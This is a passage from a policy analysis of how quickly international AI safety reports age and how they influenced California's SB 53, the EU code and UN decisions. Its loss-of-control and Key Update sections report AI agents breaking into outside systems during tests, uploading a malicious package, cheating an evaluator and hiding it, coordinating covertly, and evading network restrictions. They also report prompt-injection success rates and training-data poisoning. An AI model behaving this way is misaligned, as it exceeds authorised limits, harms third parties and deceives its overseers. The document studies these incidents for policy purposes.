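| FrontierMath | About 25% | About 10% | About 25% | 98% on its hardest tier (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The columns for early 2025 seem to contradict each other. The chair's note gives the best FrontierMath score as 25% before the year began, while the Key Update gives it as 10% in January and 25% in October. A reader of both would struggle to tell whether the score had more than doubled in ten months or stayed the same.

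The figures differ because different people tested different things. OpenAI got its 25% by testing an early, unreleased version of o3 with its own supporting software and a lot of computing power. The public version scored about 10% when Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested it in April 2025. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better software or more computing power, and noted that the test had also grown from 180 to 290 problems. The Key Update's lower figure probably comes from Epoch's tests of public models. The GPQA figures seem to have the same problem, since OpenAI's result for o3 is higher than the October score.

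Both numbers are correct. OpenAI's figure was an early sign of what was possible, and Epoch's was a fairer measure of what customers could get. To measure change over time, though, a minister should compare results from a single tester using the same questions.

The 2026 edition reports that leading models score "over 80%" on GPQA, which was true but already out of date, because Google had reported 92% before the cut-off. In July, the UN Panel's executive summary gave no scores and instead described "expert-level reasoning in mathematics and science". That description will stay current for longer than a percentage, but readers can't use it to measure progress.

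OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. OpenAI describes the test as saturated, meaning that it's too easy to distinguish between the best models. Of the three benchmarks, only FrontierMath appears among the five charts at the top of the announcement. In less than two years, Bengio's example of a surprising breakthrough had become a test that could no longer measure progress among the best models.

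### Eight claims from the 2026 edition

Benchmark scores are the easiest findings to check, but the 2026 edition contains many other kinds. The table compares eight of its claims with the evidence available in December 2026. These claims aren't a random sample, so the share that have failed is weak evidence about the edition as a whole.

| Claim in February 2026 | In December 2026 | Main reason |
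|---|---|---|
| AI agents can reliably complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour | Overtaken | The best models now complete week-long tasks half the time, though results on ordinary work are much weaker |
| AI cannot solve mathematics problems that need novel insight | Overtaken | AI has helped to solve long-standing open problems |
| There is a 50% chance that AI reaches 55% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030 | Overtaken | GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier in September |
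| At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week | Overtaken | More than a billion did by July |
| AI cannot avoid false statements with very high reliability | Standing | The UN Panel still listed factual accuracy as a limitation in July |
| Tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system is in practice | Standing | Data from OpenAI and Google staff show a large gap |
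| Most risk management is voluntary | Disputed | The EU can now fine developers, and US rules are voluntary mainly in name |
| Current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control | Disputed | Models have entered outside systems, but nobody has lost control of one in the report's sense |

Whether the half-hour claim is out of date depends on how readers interpret it. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could complete "some tasks" of that length, which is still true, but the claim is far out of date as a description of the best that AI could do. Extrapolating from METR's chart, Naam estimates that the best model available on 1 September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability.

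The edition's claim now understates what AI does on problems with a checkable answer, but it may overstate what AI does in ordinary office work, since Naam's figures for staff at Google and OpenAI are both well under half an hour.

Bengio and colleagues also projected forward from the half-hour figure. They wrote that if the length of task agents complete with 80% reliability kept doubling every seven months, it would reach hours by 2027 or 2028 and days by the end of the decade. Going from half an hour to two eight-hour working days takes five doublings. At seven months each, agents would reach two days in late 2028, but at METR's latest rate they would get there around May 2027. The edition's starting figure was roughly right for its cut-off date, so most of the difference comes from the assumed doubling time.

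The FrontierMath forecast held up even worse. Its dates were median guesses, and one model passed both thresholds within eight months of publication. The OECD scenarios in the same edition have held up better because they cover a wide range of outcomes. But the scenario in which progress stalls after 2025 now looks unlikely, at least for software.

An out-of-date figure can be harmless. For example, most policies that make sense for 700 million weekly users would still make sense for a billion.

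Whether risk management is still mostly voluntary depends on what one counts as voluntary. On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to inspect AI models, block their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, The Next Web, 2026). In the United States, a June executive order described early government access to models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

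Most measures worldwide are arguably still voluntary, since most countries have no binding rules for frontier models. But counting the leading developers gives a different answer, because those that offer their models in the EU now have legal duties, and that count is more useful to a minister. The EU had fixed the August date two years earlier, so anyone reading the edition in February could have seen when this claim would start to go out of date.

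The claims about false statements and about tests have both held up. Hong reports results from Epoch's own work that support what Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Faisal reports that Matt Putz, a METR researcher, told MIT Technology Review that tasks that need judgement are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Better models don't remove that difficulty, so the finding about tests is likely to hold in the next edition too.

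### Have AI systems come closer to loss of control?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had entered real computer systems during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the case the UN Panel examined in its first brief. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

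Meta and Google also confirmed incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Within a few months, tests at four of the leading American developers had affected real-world systems.

By the report's own definition, events have not refuted the February statement that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, though a minister who remembers it might conclude that they have. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. As far as the companies have disclosed, their staff could still stop the models. The report treats systems that merely act against their developers' intentions as a reliability problem. Its discussion of reliability includes a warning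 that agents make it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm, and the incidents support that warning.

The February statement, however, is about capabilities, and the reasons given for it have weakened. The report said that agents "reliably fail on longer tasks" and lose track of their progress. Nine months later, METR found that the best agents succeeded half the time at tasks amounting to a week's work, if the work was easy to check. The report also said that models showed rudimentary forms of the relevant behaviour in laboratories, where they typically failed in basic ways or were detected, but in 2026 the models got into real systems.

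Other reasons still hold. The edition lists evading oversight and continuing to run despite shutdown attempts among the abilities an uncontrollable AI would need. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour in its four cases misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their assigned tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in those cases, but Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks say OpenAI's agents cooperated covertly before the attacks.

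Anthropic's incidents also involved the reverse of evaluation awareness, because the models mistook the real world for a test. This was a failure of what the edition calls situational awareness, a capability it considers relevant to loss of control, but a model that makes this mistake could still do harm, for example by entering a hospital's network.

A model's tendency to misbehave can change faster than its capabilities, and in either direction. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the authorised target. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI. A doubling formula can't describe a drop from 48% to zero between two models. The result is encouraging if Astra behaves the same way outside the test, but that is harder to establish.

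Experts still disagree about the overall picture. In its October review of Anthropic, METR also pointed to the models' limited capabilities, which supports the February statement. The UN Panel titled its September press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. Both can be right, because several risk factors can be present without being strong enough to cause a loss of control. The February statement is probably still true under its original definition. But that definition sets such a high bar that the statement could remain true until very late, so a minister needs to know how much of the reasoning behind it still holds.

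### How medicine compares

Doctors have had the same problem for decades with systematic reviews, which combine the available trials on a medical question. In *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) took 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures, published between 1995 and 2005, and looked for newer evidence that would have called for an update.

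One study of medical reviews counted a review as out of date if new trials changed whether a result was statistically significant, changed the size of an effect by at least half, or if other important evidence appeared, such as evidence of a serious harm or a better treatment. Half of the reviews lasted 5.5 years or more. But 23% needed an update within two years and 15% within one, and 7% were already out of date when published.

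The rule about a change of at least half can be applied to time horizons. A quantity that doubles every *D* months grows by half in about 0.58 × *D* months:

$$a = D \log_2 1.5 \approx 0.58\,D$$

With a doubling time of four to seven months, that takes 2.3 to 4.1 months. The Safety Report's newest evidence was two months old at publication, so a time horizon measured at the cut-off would go out of date ten days to nine weeks after the report came out. METR posted its result for Claude Opus 4.6 17 days after publication. By the medical study's test, the report's two-hour figure was out of date before publication, as were 7% of the reviews in that study.

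A review of one drug is much narrower than the Safety Report, so the comparison is limited. Aspirin also stays the same when new trials change what doctors know about it, whereas terms like "leading systems" and "current AI" refer to different models within months. A finding about GPT-5 stays true of GPT-5, but it can become outdated if a report uses it to describe "current AI". That wording causes part of the ageing, and readers can correct for some of it by checking which model was tested.

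### Which findings last

The 2026 edition lists five things that most experts agreed AI could not do. In July, the UN Panel still counted four of them among AI's limitations: getting facts right reliably, working in the physical world, completing complex projects with many steps, and performing well across the world's languages. The Panel did not list the fifth, solving mathematics and science problems that need novel insight, and AI has since made some of its most famous advances in that area.

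Limits on reliability should outlast limits on the best that AI can achieve. A single success disproves a claim that AI can't do something at all, but to disprove a claim that AI can't do it *reliably*, a system has to succeed repeatedly, including in cases its developers didn't expect. Of the remaining four limits, the one on complex projects is the weakest, given METR's results on week-long tasks, but Epoch's experience with real work suggests that it still exists.

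Some of the evidence gaps that the edition lists have lasted too. In February, Bengio and colleagues complained that the public knew little about the AI systems that companies use internally, and redactions in METR's November assessment of Anthropic left much of that hidden. The edition also listed the effect of AI on AI research as a gap. METR's estimate of a doubling narrows that gap, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic remained uncertain about it.

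Numbers about the best current model go out of date soonest. A single forecast date lasts only a little longer, though a range can stay useful. In January, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. METR's November result of about a working week is close to the top of that range. A minister who had prepared for the whole range, rather than only for 24 hours, would have been roughly ready.

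## Which evidence has moved decisions?

Cotra's range of forecasts could only help a minister who heard about it and chose to act on it. Likewise, an international report's findings affect policy only if officials use them, however current and accurate they are. Even an old finding can end up in a law if it reaches the right people in time.

### Three kinds of influence

Evidence can change a specific decision. Suppose a health minister is about to approve an AI model for hospitals, reads that its safeguards are weaker outside English, and limits it to English-speaking wards. To show that the finding caused the change, an outsider would need drafts from before and after the minister read it, or a credible account from someone who was present. The change would also have to match the finding, and other explanations, such as a call from the supplier, would have to look less likely.

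Evidence can also change how officials understand a problem without settling any one decision. The sign of this is that officials who had no part in writing a report start using its categories or asking its questions. This influence is harder to prove, because they may have got the same ideas elsewhere.

Finally, officials can cite evidence from a report for a decision they made before the report was published or would have made without it. Such citations still have some value, since opponents can check whether the evidence supports the policy.

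Researchers who study how governments use evidence call these instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use. Counting citations can't tell them apart.

### From the Safety Report to California's SB 53

The clearest example comes from California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Newsom then asked a group of experts for a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, according to the Office of Senator Wiener.

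The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. They write that they "build directly upon" the first edition of the International AI Safety Report for their account of AI's capabilities and risks. They adopted the Safety Report's three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They also kept its distinction between harms with established evidence, such as scams, and harms with limited but growing evidence, such as AI-enabled biological attacks.

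Bommasani and colleagues use the evidence dilemma to support rules on transparency and incident reporting, because laws that make companies produce evidence become more attractive when policymakers lack it. They might have reached the same conclusion without the dilemma. Bommasani had helped create an index of AI developers' transparency in 2023, and the California report also argues from the history of tobacco and energy companies that misrepresented what they knew.

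Bommasani and colleagues took their categories from the Safety Report, but its evidence was already more than six months old. For the newest capabilities, they relied mostly on documents that developers publish with their models. In April, OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic had reported adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

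The California report then shaped a law. Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025, and added its main transparency rules in July, after the experts had finished. The committee analysis *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), written for a September hearing, describes the bill as an attempt to implement the experts' recommendations. When Newsom signed it on 29 September, his office called it "responsive to the recommendations in the report" (Office of Governor Newsom, 2025).

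The bill changed after the report and in the direction it recommended, which supports the claim that the report influenced the bill. Politicians do, however, have reason to credit experts they appointed. Wiener already wanted to regulate these companies, so the report probably changed what he and Newsom could agree on more than it changed his mind.

In discussing SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites the Safety Report for the three risk categories, the evidence dilemma and a projection that some models in 2026 would take about 100 times as much computing power to train as in 2023. These passages explain the subject to legislators but don't address the bill's specific numbers, such as the rule that a risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

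The final law, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), credits only the California experts and doesn't mention the Safety Report. But one of the law's findings warns of catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Those categories and examples closely match Bommasani and colleagues' summary of the Safety Report. Legislators left out the systemic risks, such as disruption to the labour market.

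This is good evidence that the Safety Report influenced how Californian lawmakers described the problem, but weak evidence that it changed what they did about it. The report's evidence was almost ten months old when Newsom signed the law, but this did little harm because its categories were still current. A year passed between the veto of one bill and the signing of the next, so a yearly report was frequent enough.

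SB 53 also requires a yearly review that such reports could inform. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must review recent evidence and advise legislators on whether to change the law's definition of a frontier model. The department must consider scientific literature and international standards. If the next Safety Report appears in February, it will come too late for the first review.

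### The EU code and its authors

Three weeks after the California report, the European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Bengio chaired one of the three working groups behind the chapter on safety and security. His vice-chair, Daniel Privitera, had been a lead writer of the Safety Report's first edition. Yet *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) never mentions the Safety Report.

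The code and the Safety Report overlap a good deal. Developers who sign the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Safety Report also covers these subjects, so Bengio may have brought the list from the report to the code.

The dates make it less likely that the Safety Report shaped the list. Samwald and colleagues tie the list to "international approaches" under a recital of the AI Act, and that recital already refers to weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before even the interim Safety Report appeared. The Act and the report probably both drew on concerns that AI researchers had been discussing for years.

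The people involved also overlap. Anka Reuel of Stanford helped write the California report and was a vice-chair for the EU code. Markus Anderljung, another vice-chair, reviewed California's draft, as did Bengio. Experts who work on several documents can carry ideas between them without a citation. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the code's chairs say the Commission appointed them as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. Leading the Safety Report may have made Bengio a more obvious choice, but he was one of the world's best-known AI scientists long before then.

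Samwald and colleagues rely on much faster sources for evidence about particular models. Developers must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, and generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. Bengio, who chairs the best-known annual review of AI risk, helped to write these rules, and their enforcement doesn't depend on an annual review.

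### The summits in New Delhi and Geneva

The 2026 Safety Report, which covers emerging risks, came out just before the New Delhi summit, but the opening of the summit's declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), presents sharing AI's benefits as the main theme and lists human capital and social empowerment among its pillars. Eighty-six countries signed, including the United States and China. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) notes that the declaration contained no concrete commitments, so there was little in it that the Safety Report could have changed.

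The UN Panel had a better chance of being heard at July's Global Dialogue in Geneva, because the UN designed the Panel and the Dialogue to work together. The Panel presented its findings there, according to the IISD (2026), a research institute that follows UN negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already drawn a political conclusion from them at the launch on 1 July, when he told governments "Do not wait" and said "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

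Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) lists the recurring themes as closing AI divides, building capacity and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and working together across borders. The Panel's report also covers all of these themes.

But governments had been raising most of these subjects for years. China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue in February, before its members had met. According to a United Nations transcript, Bengio said at the launch that member states had asked many questions about the AI divide and the concentration of power when he and co-chair Maria Ressa met them on 19 June, before they saw the published report. The Panel may therefore have reflected states' concerns as much as it shaped them.

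The Geneva summary is also a non-binding record of discussion. Showing that the Panel had changed a decision there would require finding a government that changed its position during the meeting because of the Panel's findings. Ressa herself asked, "will its Member States move?" in an interview published the day before the meeting in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

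### Four decisions in 2026

Tracing decisions back to the evidence behind them is a harder test of a report's influence than starting with documents that mention the report, where influence is easy to find.

**American access to new models.** In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The White House decided not to release the framework. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The public record doesn't show which test results or intelligence persuaded officials to act.

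Some evidence can still be ruled out. The Safety Report's evidence was more than six months old in June and couldn't have included tests of models that didn't exist yet. The UN Panel hadn't published anything. The most relevant public evidence was the AI Security Institute's April result for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. The request for 30 days' access suggests that American officials wanted to see each model for themselves.

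Reporters noticed the gap at the UN Panel's launch on 1 July. One from Al Jazeera pointed out that the US government had only just given back the Anthropic models, and asked why the Panel hadn't recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that the Panel's role wasn't to make recommendations. Ressa added that the report did include a box on Mythos.

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web, 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month. The trigger here is fairly clear, because both companies had disclosed break-ins by their AI agents during tests.

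Anthropic made its disclosures between 30 July and 9 September, so they were five to eleven weeks old by mid-October. The Commission may have known sooner, because both companies signed the EU code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. However, some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts such tests outside the AI Act.

The UN Panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident on 21 September, early enough for Commission officials to read it before sending their questions. It is not publicly known whether they did. They didn't much need the brief to learn what had happened, because they could ask the companies directly, but it could have helped them decide what to ask.

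On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

The promise to share alerts fits the summer's incidents well, and Anthropic's disclosures were two to three and a half months old when leaders made it. But both promises also fit recommendations made before the incidents. Bommasani and colleagues had called for outside evaluation and incident reporting in 2025. Leaders may have acted in November because of the incidents but chosen these measures because of the earlier work.

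**Guterres's call for a global framework.** On 23 November Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, 2026). Of the four decisions, the UN Panel most plausibly influenced this one. Guterres had received its July report and publicly used it to argue for action. By then the report's figures, which ran to May, were about six months old, and the Panel's brief on loss of control was two months old.

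Even so, Guterres had long wanted international AI governance. In July 2023 he told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN body to govern AI. The Panel's findings probably strengthened a case he already believed in and may have affected how urgently he made it. His call also doesn't commit any government to anything.

| Decision in 2026 | Most relevant public evidence | Its age | Likely part of the international reports |
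|---|---|---|---|
| US order against Anthropic's models, June | Tests of an earlier Anthropic model (the government's actual evidence is unknown) | About two months | Could not have covered the models |
| European Commission's questions, by mid-October | Companies' disclosures | Five to eleven weeks for Anthropic's | Possible help in interpreting the incidents |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Companies' disclosures and older proposals | Two to three and a half months for Anthropic's disclosures | Possible background |
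| Guterres's call, 23 November | UN Panel's July report and September brief | Two to six months | Probable support for an existing view |

The two decisions about particular companies required evidence about particular models or events, while the two broad political statements could be based on older, more general evidence. A report like the Panel's is therefore more likely to help with statements and laws than with an order against one model, though the statements of November 2026 have so far placed few demands on anyone.

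### What the public record leaves out

These four decisions are a biased sample, because they made the news. A government acting in a crisis will look for the latest facts. An education ministry writing guidance for schools, or a finance ministry planning for changes in employment, has more time and may find a broad annual review more useful. Few reporters cover such decisions, and the officials who make them rarely list what they have read.

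Neither international body seems to have published an evaluation or a survey of how policymakers use its reports. Download figures and ministers' praise wouldn't show this. Researchers could usefully interview officials before and after a new edition, look at what changed in their drafts, and include countries whose governments paid the edition little attention.

The public record also leaves out private advice. Officials may have used a confidential summary of the Safety Report, or rejected a policy because of it, without saying so publicly. Bengio's work on the report may have influenced him even though the EU code doesn't cite it. The many citations in California don't show that SB 53 would have been different without the report. Some of this may come out later in memoirs, court cases and released documents, as it often does with older decisions.

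### How an IPCC report reached British law

Climate policy has a much longer record. At the UN Panel's launch, a reporter from the news agency AFP argued that the IPCC had spent decades explaining the science and that "it didn't work". The IPCC's 2022 report lends this some support, since it estimated that net greenhouse gas emissions were 54% higher in 2019 than in 1990. But nobody knows what emissions would have been without the reports, and a global total can hide the reports' effect on particular laws.

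Britain's net-zero target is a good test of whether an international report can move a decision. In October 2018 the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming found that holding warming to that level, with little or no overshoot, would require the world's net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero around 2050. One week later, ministers in London, Edinburgh and Cardiff asked their official adviser, the Committee on Climate Change, to reconsider Britain's targets in light of the report. In May 2019 the Committee recommended cutting emissions of all greenhouse gases to net zero by 2050, replacing the existing target of an 80% cut from 1990 levels. Parliament made the new target law in June, less than nine months after the IPCC report came out.

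The British government had accepted the principle of net zero before the IPCC report came out, although ministers asked for advice because of the report and the date in the law matches the date in its finding. In March 2016 the energy minister, Andrea Leadsom, told Parliament that the question was "not whether but how". In April 2018 her successor, Claire Perry, announced that the government would ask for advice once the IPCC had reported.

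The IPCC report therefore probably affected the date and level of the target more than the decision to have one. Cost and politics also mattered. Clean technology had become cheaper, so the Committee estimated that net zero would cost 1–2% of national income in 2050, about what Parliament had accepted for the weaker target in 2008. Climate protesters filled central London in April 2019, and Theresa May, who had announced her resignation as prime minister, wanted a legacy.

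Governments also influenced the science, having requested the report at the 2015 Paris summit. *Taking Science by Surprise* (Livingston and Rummukainen, 2020) describes how the request caught many climate researchers unprepared, because few had studied a limit of 1.5°C. Readers were waiting for the report partly because their governments had requested it.

The IPCC's report also changed how the public talked about the problem. *Now or Never* (Boykoff and Pearman, 2019) examines how the media turned the IPCC's findings about 2030 into the message that the world had 12 years left to act. The IPCC had set no such deadline. A report can evidently change how people understand a problem in unintended ways.

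The Committee on Climate Change may be the most useful part of the British example for AI. It turned a global finding into a national target with a stated cost, which the IPCC couldn't have done without recommending policy. California's expert group used the Safety Report in a similar way. Most countries have no such adviser on AI, so their ministers would have to turn global findings into national targets themselves.

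The main difference is that findings about AI go out of date faster than findings about climate. Little about the 1.5°C finding changed in the nine months it took to reach British law. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles as fast as the UN Panel reports, a published figure for that length would be too low by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8 nine months later. A law based on lasting categories could still work after such a change, but a law with a capability threshold copied from the report might not.

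### Do interests and incidents decide policy anyway?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that reports hardly matter, because companies' interests and alarming events decide what governments do. SB 53 offers some support, since legislators weakened the bill without any new finding about AI that would explain the changes. Bommasani and colleagues had called third-party evaluation a key instrument for transparency, but legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators also raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

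Even Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, argues from incidents when he wants governments to act. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, on 23 September, he said that AI agents had recently escaped containment and launched cyberattacks. He called for licensing, liability insurance and a shared system for reporting incidents. He mentioned neither of the international reports he leads, though the UN Panel had published its brief on loss of control two days earlier. He may have wanted to protect the reports, since both avoid policy recommendations and his speech made several. But he evidently expected recent events to persuade the Council.

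Defenders of the reports reply that the same incident can be interpreted in several ways. A minister who hears that an AI agent broke into another company could see a software fault, an ordinary crime or an early sign of loss of control, and each interpretation would call for a different response. A report published beforehand can help the minister tell these apart. The UN Panel's brief did this for the OpenAI case by treating it as evidence about the risk factors for loss of control.

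The reply is partly right. By the summer of 2026, both SB 53 and the EU code already listed loss of control as a risk, so regulators had a category ready when the incidents came. But the international reports were only partly responsible for this. The governments at Bletchley Park had warned of "unintended issues of control" in 2023, before the first Safety Report. Years of scientific work prepared officials to understand the incidents, and the reports helped spread that work.

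Even when a law covers a type of incident, it may not cover every case. SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It separately requires them to report models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk. A break-in during a test would probably not count if it hurt nobody and involved no such deception. Under the EU code, a similar break-in could require a report within five days if it was a serious breach.

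Legislators narrowed some categories of incident in the Californian bill to those that cause actual harm, again to address opposition. The scientists' term stayed in the law, but the bill's opponents helped decide which events companies would have to report.

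## Can a slow report be made faster without losing its authority?

Sixteen days after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the International AI Safety Report's team published its first Key Update. By then the newest evidence in the full first edition was more than ten months old, and California's experts had turned to company documents for more recent evidence. The team wanted to provide newer evidence while keeping officials' trust in the report.

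Much of a report's authority comes from review, which takes time. A faster report therefore has to cover less or be checked less thoroughly. Covering less usually does less damage, because readers can see what a short report leaves out, but not which mistakes another round of comments would have caught.

### The Key Updates of 2025

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) argued in *International AI Safety Report 2025* against waiting until the next edition, because significant changes in AI can happen within months, "sometimes weeks". In Transformer, the report's leaders promised timelier evidence with the same "high standards, expert input, and backing of 30 countries".

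The two updates kept most of the expert input but had fewer writers. The full 2026 edition had 33 writers. Two lead writers and a group of 16 wrote the first update, and the group shrank to 11 for the second. Both updates still list 23 senior advisers, one fewer than the full edition, and an advisory panel from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. Neither lists the companies and civil society groups that commented on the full edition, although the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) names four Australian organisations as contributors.

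The countries' nominees gave only technical feedback, so "backing" overstates the countries' support. Governments don't approve the full editions either, so the faster format didn't remove an approval step.

The team saved time mainly by leaving subjects out. The first update covered AI's capabilities and the risks for which the evidence had changed most since January 2025. Six weeks later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) covered safeguards and risk management in *International AI Safety Report*, but left how societies can withstand and recover from harm to the full edition.

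Both updates gave policymakers information that the first edition couldn't. In January, "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering, were new and their importance was unclear. By October they had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the best systems could solve over 60% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from about 40%. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of this progress to new training methods and more computing power per answer, rather than to larger models. This finding was directly relevant to SB 53, then two weeks old, which defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it.

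The second update would have been useful to a hospital planning to let an AI agent read its email. Attackers can hide instructions in text that an agent reads, and Bengio and colleagues report that such attacks still succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten attempts. The update also covers recent research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could plant unwanted behaviour. According to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the number of companies with frameworks for managing AI risk had more than doubled, but nobody knew how well they worked.

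Even these short reports began to go out of date before publication. PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) notes that the best score on the software problems had passed 70% since the writers finished the text. The update's time-horizon figure of just over two hours was about ten weeks old. For a minister, evidence of that age was still a big improvement on evidence from the previous December.

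### How much would regular updates help?

Suppose the team published an update every four months, with two months between the last evidence and publication. Just before the next update, the newest evidence would be six months old. With the UN Panel's doubling times of seven and four months, the length of task that AI can complete would by then exceed the published figure by a factor of

$$2^{6/7} \approx 1.8 \quad \text{to} \quad 2^{6/4} \approx 2.8$$

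If the report comes out only once a year, the error reaches a factor of 4 to 11. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach almost 15 with a yearly edition and about 3.2 with updates every four months.

These figures assume that every update covers the same capability, and the Key Updates of 2025 didn't work that way. Imagine a full edition in February, an update on capabilities in June and one on safeguards in October. Each theme would then go eight months without new evidence at some point in the year:

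| Schedule | Greatest age of the evidence | Factor if capability doubles every 7 months | Factor if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly edition only | 14 months | 4 | 11 |
| Yearly edition and two updates on different themes | 10 months | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| The same figures every four months | 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |

Policymakers would get no newer information on a subject that neither update covered. The team could avoid this by putting a page of the same key figures in every update, whatever its main theme.

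The team would also have to keep publishing Key Updates, but none seems to have appeared in 2026, and the team doesn't appear to have explained why. On a page revised on 1 June 2026, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources still described the November report as the "second of 2 key updates". That wording counts updates since January 2025, so it is weak evidence that the series has ended. The team may never have planned a permanent series, since in October 2025 it called the first update a bridge to the 2026 edition. Bengio also now co-chairs the UN Panel, whose briefs serve some of the same purposes.

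Ten months have passed since the February edition, longer than the eight and a half months that readers of the first edition waited for an update.

### The UN Panel's thematic briefs

General Assembly resolution 79/325 requires the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to produce a report every year. The Panel can also publish thematic briefs when it chooses, and has promised them on "emerging or fast-moving issues". It doesn't seem to have published a list of planned subjects. This leaves it free to respond to events, but a ministry can't tell whether a brief on its own problem is coming.

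The first brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, covered a fast-moving issue. It describes how, between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps.

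The Panel drew on disclosures by both companies and an independent METR investigation, and published its brief on 21 September, about two months after the events. An annual report would have covered the events in May 2027. The brief also explains how training can produce unwanted goals and reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage similar dangers. A regulator is unlikely to find that comparison in company disclosures.

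The Panel gave up some editing to publish this fast. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly. It said it would post revised versions and keep the earlier ones listed. Like the annual report, the brief needed no UN approval.

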